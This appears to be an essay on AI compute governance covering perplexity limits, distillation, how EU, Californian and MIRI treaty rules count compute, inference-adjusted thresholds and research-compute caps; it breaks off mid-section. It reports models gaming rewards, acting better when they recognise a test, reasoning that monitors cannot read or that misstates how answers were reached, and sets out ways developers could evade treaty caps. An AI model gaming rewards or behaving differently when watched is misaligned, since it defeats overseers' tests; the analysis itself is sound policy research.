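
Developers can lower loss with better pretraining algorithms as well as with more compute, so a limit on loss would catch some of the progress that a limit on FLOP misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

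Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't run into a maximum score as ordinary benchmarks do. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which Pachocki regards as a potentially risky stage. He acknowledges that comparing companies is difficult, that the number doesn't correspond to any particular danger, that nobody knows how low it can go, and that it doesn't measure progress made after pretraining.

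A limit on pretraining loss set slightly below GPT-4's would have prevented almost none of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The company's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

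A perplexity limit would catch more of the gain now. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up as much, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI tested on code and recent models have trained more heavily on code.

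Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated in November 2026 how much progress such a limit would leave. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from the log-perplexity of its base model and its release date:

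score = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly improvement among models whose bases predict text equally well, was 6.9 points. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other material, which weakens the objection about code, at least for open models.

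If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Thirteen points of improvement would take almost two years instead of one. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially because companies under such a limit would put more effort into post-training and inference than they do today. The 52% also combines the gains from better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and anything else that improved over 18 months without lowering the base model's perplexity.

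Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He objects that it misses some gains and that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists some of his examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or leaving the test data in a format the model isn't used to. The model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. But to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie.

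He also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was less common in those with stronger base models, with ratings falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

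Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan grants this but thinks monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. A shift towards reinforcement learning would probably also increase inference compute, since much of what this training provides is longer useful chains of reasoning.

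Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and also measure what the finished model can do, how well it evades monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Of these measures, only tests of the finished model can show what longer reasoning adds, and only if the testers allow enough tokens.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more favourable to Pachocki's idea. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI down. To show how a company could game the limit, they describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick by reading the training code and data. They might find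 it harder to judge whether a company that had switched to predicting several tokens at once was getting around the limit or making a genuine improvement.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that progress would build up unused. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining algorithms while the limit was in force, and a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. Competitors could also steal them. The limit also might not prevent the outcome it is meant to delay. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the limit as a first standard that developers could extend, and would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the search for better pretraining algorithms.

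## Turning inference back into training

A developer can avoid much of the compute that long reasoning requires on every query by using extra compute once, during training. The developer runs a model with a lot of inference compute, keeps the best outputs, and trains a model on them to perform about as well with less inference. Researchers call this *distillation*. The system that produces the outputs is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*.

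The developer can then give the student a large inference budget and repeat the process. Ord describes this cycle as *iterated distillation and amplification*, where amplification means the temporary boost from extra inference. If the cycle works, a model can keep improving without a larger pretraining run. Whether a training cap prevents this depends on which computation counts toward the cap.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

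The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built at DeepMind. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network whose parameters were random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeated these steps:

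1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, and the network evaluates that position once. Moves that lead to good positions get more visits from later simulations.
2. The program plays one of the most visited moves, with some randomness early in the game, and continues against itself until the game ends.
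3. The rules of Go determine the winner.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's preferred moves and the winner directly from each position.
5. The new network plays 400 test games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it generates the next 25,000 games.

In step 4, the procedure minimises this error, apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing:

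error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

Here *v* is the result the network predicted and *z* is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, π is the search's probability of playing it and *p* is the network's. The sum runs over all moves. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's, so the network learns to approximate in one pass the probabilities that the search needed 1,600 simulations to produce. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

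After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, playing the network's most probable move, it reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search on 176 graphics chips to beat the European champion in 2015.

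So the network learned much, but far from all, of what the search had found. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Part of the gap comes from the test conditions, which allowed five seconds of search per move, compared with about 0.4 seconds during training.

Almost all the computation went into playing the games, and a rule that counted only the updates to the network would have missed it. If a game lasted about 200 moves, the 29 million games of the long run contained 5.8 billion positions. The network trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion, so it used each position about once. Choosing a move took up to 1,600 forward passes, while learning from the position took about as much computation as three, so more than 99% of the computation was inference.

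Go suits this method unusually well. The program is given the exact rules, so it can compute the position that any sequence of moves would lead to. Every game ends with a clear winner, so the training signal can't reward a bad result by mistake. The program can also generate as many new games as needed, against an opponent that improves at the same pace. A language model drafting a policy or diagnosing a patient has none of these advantages.

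### Generating training data for language models

Language-model developers can do something very similar in mathematics and programming. A reasoning model makes many attempts at a problem, an answer checker discards the failures, and the developer trains a model on the chains of thought that succeeded. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3.

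A developer can also add a model's best outputs to the pretraining text for a new model. This is attractive because good text is scarce. Ord cites an estimate that the internet holds about 30 times as much unused text as GPT-4 was pretrained on, but much of it is poor. Court documents show that Meta trained on a collection of pirated books because it couldn't match GPT-4 without them. Ord suggests that a model could write many essays, edit them intensively, and keep those it rates as most original and accurate. He also suggests that a model could sort good human-written text from bad.

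Reinforcement learning combines generation and training in one process, because the model has to produce attempts before anyone can score them. By the usual rules of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it. If the developer trains once on a fraction *f* of the tokens that the same model generates, then:

share of compute used for generation = 1 / (1 + 3*f*)

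If a developer trains on every attempt a model generates, generation takes 25% of the compute. That share rises to 77% if the developer trains on a tenth of the attempts, and to 97% if it trains on a hundredth. Generation takes more than half of the compute once the developer discards more than two-thirds of what the model writes. Its share of chip time is larger than its share of FLOP, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can train on many at once.

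Developers rarely publish how post-training compute is split between generating attempts and training on them. Ord estimates that Grok 4's post-training used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Pretraining used about as much, so generation would have used about an eighth of the compute for the two stages combined if xAI trained on every attempt, and well over a third if it trained on a tenth of them.

### How much ability survives distillation

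A student model can learn to reproduce a teacher's long reasoning or just its final answers. Only the second approach saves tokens, but the first can still save compute if the student is smaller than the teacher. The evidence is stronger for savings from smaller models. One example is the small model in *Scale or Reason?* that learned from examples of reasoning.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and similar methods can reduce the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten. In one example, a team of six trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, using about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. In a related method, expert game-playing programs guide the training of a new one. The new program needed about a tenth as many training steps as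 one trained from scratch and performed 42% better in the end, so a student can surpass its teacher.

A tenfold saving is probably too high as a general estimate. It rests partly on how much smaller the students were than their teachers, which doesn't show that they were equally capable. In the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models used 60% less training compute than ordinary models of equal performance, a factor of 2.5. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure such savings. Most of the experiments also predate reasoning models.

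A small student model also has limited capacity. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues that found a critical size below which a model can't learn rare, complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. That would seriously limit the distillation of expert reasoning, which involves many rare cases.

Much less is known publicly about compressing long reasoning into short answers. In Ord's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7, most of the reasoning model's advantage disappeared at its predecessor's answer length. This hints that such compression may be difficult, but it isn't a direct test of distillation, because 3.7's training was meant to make long reasoning work, not to make it unnecessary. A student model's fixed number of layers also limits how much sequential reasoning it can compress into an immediate answer.

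### What the rules count

The European Commission's guidelines cover generated data in the most detail. To decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to generate non-public training data, even for outputs the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to select from. For ordinary general-purpose models, the guidelines count only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates.

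The broader measure still has gaps. A developer needn't count the computation used to generate publicly accessible data, since it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. It also needn't count the computation used to train a teacher model or a separate model that scores answers. But a developer that starts from an existing model's parameters must include the computation that trained that model. Two student models with the same teacher can therefore have very different official totals, depending on whether they started from the teacher's parameters or only learned from its answers.

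California's law is less specific. It counts compute used for reinforcement learning, which presumably includes generating the model's attempts during training. But the definition in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't mention separately generated data, discarded outputs or teacher models.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. It lists reinforcement learning and iterative self-play as examples, so a process like AlphaGo Zero's would probably count in full. But a separate job that only writes answers to a file doesn't optimise parameters. On a literal reading, a developer could generate the data first, train on it later, and count only the training compute.

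To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer pretrains a student with 30 billion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens. It also has a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, trained earlier on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher makes 300 million attempts at checkable problems, at 10,000 tokens each. A checker keeps a tenth of them, and the student trains on those. The table gives compute in units of 10²³ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 10 units.

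| Computation | Amount | Running total | EU guidelines | SB 53 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 7.2 | 7.2 | Counts | Counts | Counts towards 10²⁴ limit |
| Training it on the kept answers | 0.5 | 7.7 | Counts | Counts | Counts towards 10²³ post-training limit |
| Generating the kept answers | 0.6 | 8.3 | Counts unless public | Unclear | Unclear |
| Generating the discarded answers | 5.4 | 13.7 | Counts unless public | Unclear | Unclear |
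| Training the teacher | 120 | 134 | Doesn't count | Unclear | Separate run |

The student's parameter updates took 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below a cap of 10²⁴. Including all the generated answers raises the total to 1.4 × 10²⁴, which exceeds the cap only because the discarded answers are counted. The European threshold is higher, and the student would exceed it only if the teacher's training were also counted, which the guidelines don't require. If the developer published the generated data, the student's official European total would fall to 7.7 × 10²³, but competitors could then use the data too.

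MIRI's separate post-training limit could be stricter here. Training on the kept answers uses about half of the 10²³ FLOP allowed, but including the compute used to generate answers brings the total to more than six times the limit. The draft's commentary says this limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but its definition covers any training after pretraining. The limit applies to a single run, and the draft doesn't specify whether repeated cycles on one model are added together. Two cycles like the one in the example would together exceed 10²³ FLOP even if only the training on kept answers counted.

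The teacher is a harder problem for the treaty. Nobody could legally train a teacher above the cap once the agreement was in force, but many existing models above the cap would still be free to download, and running one isn't a training run. Their abilities could therefore pass into new models that stay under the cap, and each new model could be the starting point for further cycles.

The draft has another safeguard that doesn't depend on counting. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and training data, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could see that the data came from a stronger model and refuse permission. Runs below 10²² FLOP get no such check, and one just under that limit could train the student in the example on about 5.6 million of the teacher's answers. If the checker again kept a tenth, sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored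 cluster the draft allows, would need about twelve weeks at peak speed to generate them. The developer could work faster in a declared data centre, where generating training data may look much like ordinary use.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close the gap. A regulator could apply the rules to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Under the AI Act, either rule would cover the student in the example, since its teacher took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its own count is above 10²⁴. The first rule seems better, because a fixed tenfold adjustment would be too strict for some students and too lenient for others. Anthony Aguirre's recursive counting rule would extend the same principle to a whole chain of models.

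Any such rule works only if regulators know the teacher exists. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher that a developer never releases and uses only to train a smaller model for sale. Ord notes that the AI Act's duties begin only when a developer places a model on the EU market, so a company could run several training cycles before outsiders learned how capable its best model was. SB 53 does better because it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

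### Falling costs

Generating and discarding hundreds of millions of answers is practical only if inference is cheap. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at a given level of performance falls about 73-fold a year. He multiplied each model's price per output token by the number of tokens it used, tracked the lowest cost of reaching each of several scores over time, and took the median rate of decline. At that rate, a data set that costs $10 million to generate today would cost about $140,000 in a year, using a new model that scores as well.

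The estimate is very uncertain. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the scores with the tightest statistical fit, the rate was 32,000-fold a year. This was mainly because o1, which was very expensive to run, distorted the trend at one score. Without that score, the rate was 27-fold. He also cites Epoch AI's estimates of price declines, which range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold.

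These are changes in price, whereas a cap is measured in FLOP. Better chips and lower profit margins make generation cheaper without changing the FLOP it requires. Smaller models and shorter answers reduce both price and FLOP, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute. Even a rule that counts the FLOP used to generate discarded answers will therefore allow more useful data each year, though probably not 73 times more.

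### Beyond checkable problems

Nobody outside the companies knows how far repeated cycles can take a language model. In October 2025, Ord thought these cycles might lead to rapid self-improvement, but he listed several ways they could fail. Gains might level off after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model or take too long, or the engineering might take years. He also considered it a warning sign that no company had visibly made the method work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla concluded in August 2026 that the conditions for such a loop were in place, but it's impossible to tell from public data whether any company is running one.

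The method is most promising in mathematics and programming, where a checker can reject most bad answers before a model learns from them. Where checkers are weaker, errors can build up because the next model learns from the wrong answers they pass. For essays or political strategy, the judge is usually another AI model, so repeated cycles may train the student to produce whatever that judge rates highly. Ord thinks the method could produce superhuman ability in several checkable fields without producing it in every field.

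Skill at problems with checkable answers might carry over to other work, since careful reasoning is useful in both. To test this, a developer could run several training cycles on mathematics and code alone, then have human experts grade each new model's answers to legal or medical questions at a fixed answer length.

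## Adjusting training caps to allow for inference

None of the main rules on training compute has a limit that changes with how much inference a model will use, but some give regulators other ways to take inference into account.

### What the rules say about inference

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that excludes inference compute. But under Article 51, a model also poses systemic risk if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The article doesn't specify how much inference compute to use when judging capabilities. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and the types of input and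 output. Recital 111 adds autonomy, scalability and access to tools.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives scaffolding, the software that runs a model in loops and connects it to tools, as one reason a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk. The Commission could therefore designate a 10²⁴ FLOP model as posing systemic risk if heavy inference makes it dangerous, but someone would first have to notice the danger.

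Developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its chapter on safety and security tells them to consider "the computing resources available at inference time" when they assess risks. Their tests must bring out a model's full abilities, for example by adapting inference compute, and match what likely misusers could achieve. Test teams must get "adequate compute budgets" for long, parallel and repeated runs. The code suggests at least 20 business days for testing but gives no figure for compute.

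The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' practices with this requirement. It lists practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts per question in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, five attempts raise that to only about 5%. The code also covers only models that already count as posing systemic risk, so a developer whose models are all below the threshold needn't run these tests.

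California's regulators have less discretion. The definition of a frontier model in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't mention the computation used to run the model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates every year but can't adopt them itself.

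*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would permit ordinary inference, so people could keep running existing models, including those above the training cap. Owners of more than 16 connected H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors would check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. The treaty's technical body could restrict the chips' speed or the bandwidth between them to make inference easier to distinguish from training. If it couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. None of these rules limits how long a model may reason. The draft's definition of frontier AI methods also excludes techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so it doesn't seem to cover better ways of organising a long search.

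Smaller clusters would need no monitoring. At peak speed, sixteen H100s could generate about 7.5 billion tokens a day with a 91-billion-parameter model, the size that makes best use of 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Even at a tenth of that speed, one day's output would be more than seven times AISI's largest test budget. MIRI acknowledges that inference scaling could weaken a plan that assumes AI progress requires large training runs. In 2025, MIRI thought the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon.

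### A lower threshold with a safety margin

The simplest adjustment is to lower the training limit by as much training compute as inference can replace:

margin = orders of magnitude of extra inference / exchange rate

Suppose a regulator expects users to increase inference a hundredfold (two orders of magnitude). At an exchange rate of 1.4, this replaces 2 / 1.4, or about 1.43, orders of magnitude of training compute. To compensate, the regulator would have to lower its training threshold by a factor of about 27. MIRI's cap would fall from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

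The table shows where the same formula would put MIRI's cap under other assumptions.

| Extra inference | Exchange rate 1.4 | Exchange rate 1.0 | Exchange rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 100 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²² | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000 times | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The appropriate cap depends heavily on the exchange rate. The rate of 1.4 is for inference measured in tokens. For inference measured in FLOP, the rate is 0.7 to 1.0, and a hundredfold increase in inference would call for a training cap between 1.4 × 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP.

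The formula also assumes that inference can keep replacing training indefinitely, which is often false. Under Villalobos and Atkinson's rules of thumb, inference can save only about one order of magnitude of training compute on most language tasks. A cap of 10²³ would then be low enough no matter how much inference a user added. On tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably, inference might save three or four orders of magnitude, so the cap would need to be between 10²⁰ and 10²¹. Any single cap will therefore be too strict for some uses or too lenient for others.

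A lower cap is also harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, could reach 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in 27 days. To make that run take two years, the treaty would have to limit unmonitored clusters to less than one H100, and MIRI already expects that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A training run at the lower cap would cost about $37,000 instead of $1 million, so many more people could afford to break the rule. The cap would also forbid a great deal of harmless research.

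A lower cap also doesn't affect models that already exist. Anyone could run the downloadable ones with a hundred times more inference, and the margin would limit only what new models could add to that.

If a threshold triggers duties, the burden of adding a margin is mostly administrative. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024 and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10²⁴, but hundreds of models exceeded 10²³. The chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter of the European code said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter. A threshold of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would probably cover many more, so the EU would need lighter duties for most of them. The Commission could lower the threshold without a new law, since Article 51 lets it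 amend the threshold as technology develops.

### Adding inference to the training total

Pistillo and Villalobos would leave the threshold unchanged and count unusually heavy inference towards it. They treat inference two to three orders of magnitude above a normal baseline as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. In mathematics and coding, they would count inference five to six orders of magnitude above the baseline as three to four orders of magnitude of training compute.

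In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP per request, and its developer uses 10¹⁵ instead. They add two orders of magnitude, so the model counts as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and exceeds the European threshold. (They describe the increase in inference as three orders, but it is four.)

This rule improves on a general margin because a model used only for short answers keeps its original limit. But the example's baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP per request is much too low, since a model of this size uses roughly that much for a single token. An ordinary 500-token answer takes about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP, almost three orders of magnitude more, so the rule would treat nearly every 10²⁴ FLOP model as a 10²⁶ FLOP one. With the 500-token answer as the baseline, the 10¹⁵ FLOP in the example would be an increase of only about elevenfold, and the model would end up near the European threshold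 instead of well above it.

Even with a corrected baseline, users choose how much inference to buy, so a developer that publishes its model for download can't know the final total. The model could cross the threshold years later because one customer ran it for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos question whether many developers could afford enough inference to get around the threshold. They also warn that a regulator would have to watch hundreds of small models, because inference can save so much training compute in mathematics and coding.

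### A lower line for reasoning models

Ord suggests a two-part threshold that would cover every model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model above a lower number, such as 10²⁴, that its developer had post-trained for heavy inference. At an exchange rate of 1.4, the gap of two orders of magnitude allows for about 630 times more inference.

The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-R1, which is outside both the European and Californian thresholds. It would exempt a model of the same size that can't use a long chain of thought productively.

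Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated and would make the cutoff less clear, although current thresholds work because their cutoff is clear. A regulator would have to define post-training for heavy inference, and the amount of compute is a poor guide because the first reasoning models needed only about 1% more compute than their base models. Many leading developers now routinely include reasoning training, so the lower threshold could apply to almost every new general-purpose model. The rule would also not cover a user who draws thousands of samples from a model without reasoning training.

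MIRI's treaty could apply the same idea without a second numerical limit if the technical body left reasoning training off its list of approved techniques. But the list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP, which is 1% of the compute in a 10²⁴ FLOP run. A developer could pretrain an ordinary model under supervision and then try to add the reasoning training in a run below that threshold, which needs no approval.

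### Testing at the largest plausible budget

All these adjustments still use training compute to guess what a model can do. Ord also suggests that regulators rely more on testing the model itself with large inference budgets. He notes that the EU's AI Act would allow this but SB 53 would not. Such tests would catch gains from better algorithms and distillation as well as from inference.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, works this out as three additions to the European code:

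- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for each call to the model.
- They would test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they make available.
- For high-risk uses, they would log the full chains of thought and show them to auditors on request.

The poster's example is a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the training threshold. The model looks safe when it answers single questions at a standard budget, but the agent can look for weak points, test attacks and search the web for newly published flaws. Caparelli Piochi notes that such an agent may call the model hundreds of times. A customer could also send the same question a thousand times and choose among the answers. A declared limit per call is therefore a poor guide to the total, and a useful declaration would have to cover the whole task.

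Caparelli Piochi also acknowledges that developers control the budget only when they run the model themselves. For a downloadable model, they could only publish the information. Logs help only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and researchers have found that it doesn't always.

A regulator would have to set a budget before it could enforce such a test. The European code's requirement to match likely misusers is a sensible starting point, but a lone criminal and a government can afford very different amounts. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, someone with $1,000 can buy 100 million tokens for one task, and someone with $100,000 can buy 10 billion.

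Testing at the second budget would be extremely expensive. AISI's set of 71 cybersecurity challenges, with ten attempts at each, would cost about $710,000 at 100 million tokens per attempt and $71 million at 10 billion. The regulator therefore also needs a rule for extrapolating from smaller tests. One possibility would work like this:

1. Test the model at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens per task.
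2. If the last tenfold increase added less than one percentage point, treat the score as having levelled off. This is the criterion McFadyen and colleagues used.
3. Otherwise, assume that each further tenfold increase will add as much as the last one did, up to the maximum score.

Suppose a model scores 20%, 32% and 44% at the three budgets, and the regulator considers 60% dangerous. The rule predicts 68% at 10 billion tokens, so the model fails even though nobody has seen it score above 44%. The prediction may be too high, because curves often flatten, or too low, if someone later finds a better way to use the tokens. If token prices fall, more users will be able to afford larger budgets, so one test before release isn't enough.

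Capability tests work well in a licensing or reporting system, but they come too late to replace MIRI's cap. They are also expensive, so the regulator needs a way to decide which models to test.

### Limiting the compute that goes into AI research

Companies also use compute to find better algorithms and generate training data, and much of that compute is used outside any single large training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of its compute that a company can use to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. The proposal would not limit customers' use of the models, and the share of compute that serves them would rise from about a fifth to 51%.

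Each company would log what its chips were doing and sort the work into categories. Training, data generation, experiments with algorithms, and the company's own use of models for any of these would count as capabilities research. So would work that made AI both safer and more capable. Customer conversations would count if the company later trained on them. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

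This proposal would close much of the gap that distillation creates in training caps. A company that ran a teacher model for months to produce training data would use up its research allowance, whether or not it kept the answers. Unlike a training cap, the limit would also cover the many experiments needed to make a training run more efficient.

The proposal slows the arrival of better models but does not limit what customers can get from current ones. It could even make heavy inference cheaper by moving compute from research to customers. It also limits research's share of compute rather than the amount, so if a company's total compute grew 3.3-fold, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the original.

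Dean and Larsen admit that the categories are hard to define. They worry most that a company could cheat by doing research on outside computers or by giving capabilities work a harmless label. A model that helps write software for the safety team may also be improving tools that the whole company uses. Perplexity limits don't require anyone to judge the purpose of each job, but they don't capture what happens after pretraining.

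### Whether to keep compute thresholds

Some critics want to stop using compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that because compute is a cost, AI companies already want to use less of it for the same result, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Banks, by comparison, generally want to grow even though American law regulates them more strictly as they do. As an example, the essay cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

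If regulators keep raising the training compute threshold to follow the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same abilities below it, but if they leave it fixed, it will eventually cover much of the industry. The essay favors adapting existing laws and developing technical standards and safety tests, though it would accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs. Inference scaling strengthens the argument against relying on the threshold, because a developer below it can now improve a model without further training.

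Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published later in 2024, replies that regulators need some way to choose which models to test. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive. If every developer had to run them, small companies would suffer most, and nearly all the tests would be on models that obviously lack such capabilities. Other criteria, such as the number of users or the harm a model has caused, are available only after release. The article proposes a two-stage system in which training compute determines who has to test and only the test results can lead to restrictions.

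Transformer considered OpenAI's o1 a manageable problem for training-compute thresholds. Regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or extend the duty to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The last option seems best because it would cover DeepSeek-R1 without an estimate of how much training compute a given amount of inference replaces. Regulators would need only a quick, cheap comparison at a generous token budget, followed by full tests of the models that do well.

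The case for keeping thresholds as a filter is stronger than the case for abolishing them, even though the link between compute and capability has weakened since 2024. The critics show that a regulator has to keep revising the threshold and shouldn't rely on it alone, but they offer no cheaper way to choose models for testing before release. If Ord is right about the most capable models, they are still likely to be above a well-chosen threshold. The Claude models that fall below 10²⁶ are a reason to lower California's threshold, as Anthropic has recommended, rather than to abolish it.

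That defence works only for a threshold that triggers tests, because regulators can start with a margin of one order of magnitude and correct it as test results come in.

A cap has to be low enough from the start, because once a dangerous model has been trained, people may copy it. MIRI would therefore have to plan for the tasks on which inference helps most, where the margin might be four orders of magnitude. That would put the cap at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too low for any inspectorate to enforce. A treaty meant to prevent these capabilities entirely would therefore have to control inference as well as training.

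## The proposal to cap inference in FLOP per second

One proposal would limit both training and inference. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prohibit AI systems from using more than 10²⁷ FLOP to produce any output, including the FLOP used to train the model, or running faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The first limit therefore also caps training, while the second applies only when a system is running. Aguirre is a physics professor, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the essay.

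### The limits and the plan for introducing them

Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control, and "full" AGI, meaning AI that is highly autonomous, works in every field and does at least as well as top human experts. He treats the compute caps as a backstop against superintelligence. For AGI he relies more on licensing and strict liability, which makes a developer pay for any harm its system causes, even if the developer wasn't careless.

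| What the rule does | Total compute | Speed while running |
|---|---|---|
| Requires reports to a regulator | above 10²⁵ FLOP | above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Exempts small systems from strict liability | below 10²⁶ FLOP at most | below 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at most |
| Prohibits the system | above 10²⁷ FLOP | above 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

Developers would at first send in good-faith estimates every quarter. Later they would have to attach a cryptographically certified compute figure to each output. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the caps:

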